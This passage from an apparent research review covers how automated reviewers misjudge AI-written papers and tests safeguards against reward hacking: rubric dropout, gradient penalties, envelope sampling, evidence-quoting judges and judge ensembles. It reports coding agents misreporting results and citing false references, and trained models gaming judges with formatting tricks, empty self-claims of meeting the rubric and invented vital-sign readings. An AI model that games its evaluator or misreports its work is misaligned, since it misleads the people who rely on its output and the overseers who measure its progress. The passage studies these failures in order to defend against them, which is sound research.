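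Automated reviewers gave much lower scores to the three papers released from this version of the system, which are apparently the same three that the workshop reviewed. The Stanford reviewer gave them an average of 2.40. In a comparison by Miyai and colleagues, an automated reviewer gave them an average of 2.75, with 3.25 for the best. The workshop's reviewers applied a lower standard than ICLR's main conference, so a 6 from them is not equivalent to a 6 on the scale that the automated reviewers imitate. But people thought one of the papers was good enough for the workshop, which a developer would not have expected from either automated average.

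### Why agreement on human-written papers may not carry over

An automated reviewer's acceptances are less reliable when fewer of the papers are good, even if its error rates stay the same. In Yamada and colleagues' 2025 sample, where ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers, about 56% of the automated reviewer's acceptances matched the conference's. If only 10% of a research system's papers were good, the same error rates would mean that only about 15% of the acceptances were correct. That 10% is close to the share of FARS papers with an average human rating of 6.

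The error rates may also change, because features that accompany quality in human-written papers may not accompany it in machine-written ones. People who write clearly and present their results well may also tend to run careful experiments, but a language model can write clearly about an experiment that is too small or never took place. FARS did better on presentation than on soundness or contribution, and a reviewer that has learned to treat presentation as a sign of good research would overrate such papers. Familiarity may cause other errors, such as the preference for AI-written papers that Li and colleagues found in their resubmission study.

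A review of the manuscript alone also assumes that the authors did what they describe. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on 117 papers that three general-purpose coding agents had written across 13 areas of computer science. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its code, results and references:

| Agent | Stanford reviewer's average | Results or methods did not match the files | False or incorrect references |
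|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

The Stanford reviewer scored Claude Code's papers higher than Codex's. Claude Code's papers tended to be more ambitious, while Codex often ran small pilot studies and described them honestly, so the ranking may be reasonable as a judgment of the science as written. But the scores did not reveal that almost a third of Claude Code's papers misreported their results or methods, about six times the rate for Codex. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. However, they knew that agents had written the papers, and their own inspection focused on integrity rather than novelty.

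Giving automated reviewers the code and results helps, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues also had all three agents review every paper with access to its files. All three gave a 0 to a Kimi Code paper on privacy that the Stanford reviewer had scored at 5.3. But they gave an average of 5.33, one of the highest in the collection, to a Claude Code paper on compilers that claimed results for 87 test programs when its files supported only 20.

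The reviewer can also be too harsh. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* found that the original AI Scientist reviewer rejected all seven of the system's own papers, but also nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted. Its rejections are therefore weak evidence about the quality of machine-written papers in particular.

These problems matter most when developers use automated scores to measure progress. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on human-written papers, then used it to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more compute. The trend may be real, but newer models also write better, which could itself raise scores, and human reviewers have judged only three selected papers from this system. The Stanford scores also rise across systems, from 2.29 for the 2024 AI Scientist to 5.00 for FARS. On the 2025 scale,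 the human averages rose only from 3.6 to about 4.0. The two human panels differed too much for an exact comparison, but their scores offer little support for a gain of 2.7 points.

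## Safeguards that have been tested

Researchers have tried to make automated scores harder to game by changing the reward during training, correcting the judge beforehand, requiring evidence for each point, and combining several judges. The training experiments used outputs much shorter than a research paper, so they are better evidence about how a safeguard works than about how much it would help a paper-writing system.

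### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every training step. If one criterion asks for a well-organized answer, a model can satisfy it on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* tests a countermeasure. At each step, the training program randomly removes some of the criteria, usually about 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is included. ProRubric, the remedy from the clinical-consultation study, instead changed how the criteria are combined.

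The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another family, graded each Qwen3 model's answers to separate test questions. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

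The gap between the two judges' scores is hard to interpret by itself, because Sonnet may simply be stricter. The researchers therefore looked at how the gap changed during training. If Sonnet scored every answer 20 points too low, its curve would lie 20 points below the true one but would still rise whenever quality rose. A fixed bias in GPT-4o-mini would likewise shift that judge's curve without changing its shape. If one curve rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must have changed.

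In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The researchers allow that Sonnet might have become harsher on the kind of answer the model was learning to write. But they also found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's scores were the unreliable ones.

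The table gives Sonnet's scores, as percentages. All but the peaks are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test questions | Parameters | Peak, no dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
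| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate helped in every row, but dropout only slowed the decline. On science questions, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have preserved more quality than continuing with dropout. The peaks are slightly overstated because each is the best of about 30 checks, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference on science questions. A developer who can run periodic checks with a stronger judge should use them to decide when to stop.

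The medical gains are also uncertain. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table may be due to chance. The largest model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are less likely to be.

Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If the program independently drops each of two such criteria half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a whole. In the main comparisons, it raised Sonnet's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the repeated setting, where an earlier pair of runs had favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

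Two other changes to the medical reward lowered the largest model's score. Removing 60% of the criteria brought it to 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout. Giving more weight to criteria that separated the answers in a batch brought it to 27.0, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria. The medical training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so half a rubric still covered many aspects of an answer. A paper reviewer with seven ratings would cover much less if half were removed.

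Developers can also change the training algorithm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that trained on school mathematics problems under a weak judge and learned to raise its score by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. A penalty on KL divergence curbed this, and so did a penalty on steep gradients, which steers training away from places where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward. The gradient penalty gave higher final accuracy, but the researchers warn that it could cause gaming with some judges.

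### Envelope sampling

Expert labels can correct a judge before training starts, but a small random sample of ordinary outputs will usually miss the rare ones that the judge badly overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a different way to choose what the experts label:

1. Train a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from the trial copy, and favour those that it seldom produces when choosing which to keep.
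3. Have experts label the outputs that remain.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge.
5. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

The trial copy has already learned some of the judge's weaknesses, so its outputs reveal them. Favouring rare outputs keeps the copy's favourite trick from taking up all the experts' time. In the simplest version, an output that the trial copy produces with probability s gets the weight

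w = 1 / (s + (1 − s)e^(−βσ))

Here β is how strongly training optimises for the reward, and σ is a limit on how much the judge's error can vary between outputs. The sampler keeps the output with probability w / e^(βσ). If βσ is 2, it keeps almost every draw of a very rare output, but only 24% of the draws of an output that the copy produces half the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this sampling minimises an upper bound on the quality lost in training. The proof assumes that the judge's errors stay within a known limit, an assumption that developers usually can't verify.

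In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B turned transcripts of doctor–patient conversations into clinical notes. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note on the completeness of nine elements, including vital signs, and gave credit for invented readings. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, and the judge scored it 18 out of 18.

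GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the judge's rubric to fix the errors that these labels exposed. These were the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
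| Trained after envelope sampling | 0.658 | 1.0% |

If 1.6% of notes have three or more invented vital signs, a random sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including one of them. The rubrics based on ordinary notes discouraged unsupported readings, but only by capping or reducing the score for that element, whereas the rubrics based on envelope samples gave the element zero.

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but training barely improved the notes. Their quality rose from 0.651 to 0.658, which is well within the margin of error. The weighting may not have been necessary. In a shorter comparison, labelling the trial copy's outputs without weights gave a quality of 0.680, compared with 0.666 for envelope sampling. It left 1 note in 192 with three or more invented vital signs, while envelope sampling left 4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the experts what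 an optimised model writes. The weighting did matter in simulations where the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because the trial copy then concentrated on the most overrated kind.

For research papers, a developer could run the revision system against its reviewer for a few rounds, have experts examine the resulting papers, and correct the reviewer before the real run.

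### Judges that must quote their evidence

A judge may give an answer credit merely for stating that it meets a criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found an extreme case in a Qwen2.5 model. The model had first been trained to imitate answers written to satisfy science rubrics, and then trained on rubric scores. When asked for a physics derivation, it wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks.

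A keyword search flagged three-quarters of the model's answers for claims like these. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with new instructions not to reward such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or contained a request for an answer but no answer.

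Regrading with the new instructions cut the average score across all 4,096 answers from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check on quotations then cut it to 0.404, so regrading accounted for about 96% of the drop. Because the instructions both warned the judge about empty claims and required quotations, the experiment can't show which helped more. The instructions described a specific trick, whereas general requests for strictness mostly lower every score.

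In another run, the model wrote outlines containing instructions to provide an example or discuss an effect, but it did neither. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A model with a different first stage of training scored 0.894 before regrading and 0.889 after. This small drop is limited evidence of honesty, because the judge regraded only the 1.7% of the model's answers that the keyword search had flagged, and the average could hardly have fallen further. The result also provides little evidence about whether the stricter judge treats honest answers fairly.

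The researchers used the stricter judge to grade answers, not to supply rewards. A model trained against it might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote. A quotation also proves only that the text contains a claim, and a paper can report an ablation that was never run. A judge of research papers would therefore have to quote from logs and result files. The people who audited FARS's papers were able to inspect these files.

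### Averaging reviewers or taking the lowest score

In 2023, two groups tested ensembles, which replace one reward model with several. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and lowering the average when the models disagreed. When the scores were used to choose the best of many answers, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation. Averaging failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty.

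Eisenstein et al. (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some flawed outputs still got high scores from every member.

A short formula shows why shared errors limit the benefit. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

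J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

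Selection and training can still exploit errors that the members of an ensemble share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble with a shared bias leads towards the model that is best according to the biased average.

Developers also can't find an error that all the judges share by looking for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone can't identify such an error. Suppose every judge overrates papers with bold introductions by half a point. The scores would be the same if bold introductions really made papers half a point better, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

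Afrin and Shihab also used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge picked a correct answer for 13 questions, compared with 12 for averaging the scores and 9 for the best single judge. None of the rules differed significantly from averaging, but the test could have missed a useful difference because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. Averaging reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answer.

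Taking the lowest of several judges' scores helps only if the trick fails on at least one judge and the scores have first been put on a common scale. At Agents4Science, GPT-5's average score was almost two points below Gemini's, so the lower raw score would usually be GPT-5's, and Gemini's would add little.

In more recent training experiments, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to how confident an ensemble of four language models was, on average, that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. With a single evaluator, including the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse. Research papers seldom come with an answer key, but a developer might get some of the same benefit from papers with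 planted errors.

A shared blind spot can also spread to work the judges never saw. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

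A majority vote of five judges did little better. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of such questions. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. AI reviewers already tend to mark down papers about the failures of AI models, so training on a panel of them could similarly teach a research system to avoid such papers.

### A sound before-and-after test

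Whatever safeguards a developer uses, someone still has to check whether the tuned system's papers are better. This check first requires a held-out reviewer from a different model family, which the developer must not use to choose drafts or decide when to stop. If developers keep consulting this reviewer and adjusting the system, the reviewer becomes a second optimisation target.

Choosing a held-out reviewer from a different model family doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent or that it is a reliable standard of quality. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Using two held-out reviewers would at least show whether the result depends on the choice of reviewer.

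Each held-out reviewer, with its model version fixed, should score the original and final versions several times, and these scores should play no part in selecting papers or drafts. The final version should also be chosen by a rule set in advance, such as "the draft from round five" or "the draft that the system's own reviewer scored highest". Taking the held-out reviewer's highest score across five drafts would reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

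The test also needs an edit-only control, in which the same papers go through the same number of rounds with the same reviewer, but the system is not allowed to run new experiments. If the full system gains 0.9 points with the held-out reviewer and the edit-only version gains 0.6, only 0.3 points can be credited to the new research. The developer can calculate this difference by comparing the scores of the two final drafts, which removes any noise from the original draft's score.

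The number of papers required for a paired comparison is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

Here g is the average gain to detect and s is the standard deviation of the changes across papers. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, n = 7.84 / 0.09, or about 87 papers. Detecting a gain of 0.15 takes four times as many. If different papers go through the full and edit-only versions, each group needs about 174 papers to detect a gain of 0.3. With 30 papers, the number in the AppliedScientist study, the smallest reliably detectable gain would be about 0.5 points.

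Extra readings can reduce the number of papers needed. Suppose half the variance in the score changes comes from repeat-run noise when the reviewer reads each version of a paper once. Reading each version four times cuts the total variance from 1 to 0.625 and the number of papers needed from 87 to about 55. At AppliedScientist's cost of $65 per paper, that saves about $2,000 in revisions for each version of the system, probably much more than the extra automated readings cost.

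Human ratings are so noisy that testing for the same gain requires a large sample. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate that detecting a gain of 0.45 points takes 150 papers, detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes about 333 papers and 2,000 hours of reviewing. Blinded ratings of a smaller sample can still reveal a large gain or loss. For small gains, a side-by-side comparison is more practical. If experts truly prefer one version 65% of the time, about 85 pairs, each judged by one expert, are enough to detect that preference.

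The experts should see the two versions in random order, without knowing how either was produced, and have access to the code and results. They should judge separately which paper is better and whether each paper's claims match its evidence. The most informative comparison is between the full system's draft and the edit-only draft, because experts could prefer the full system's draft to the original for its better prose alone.
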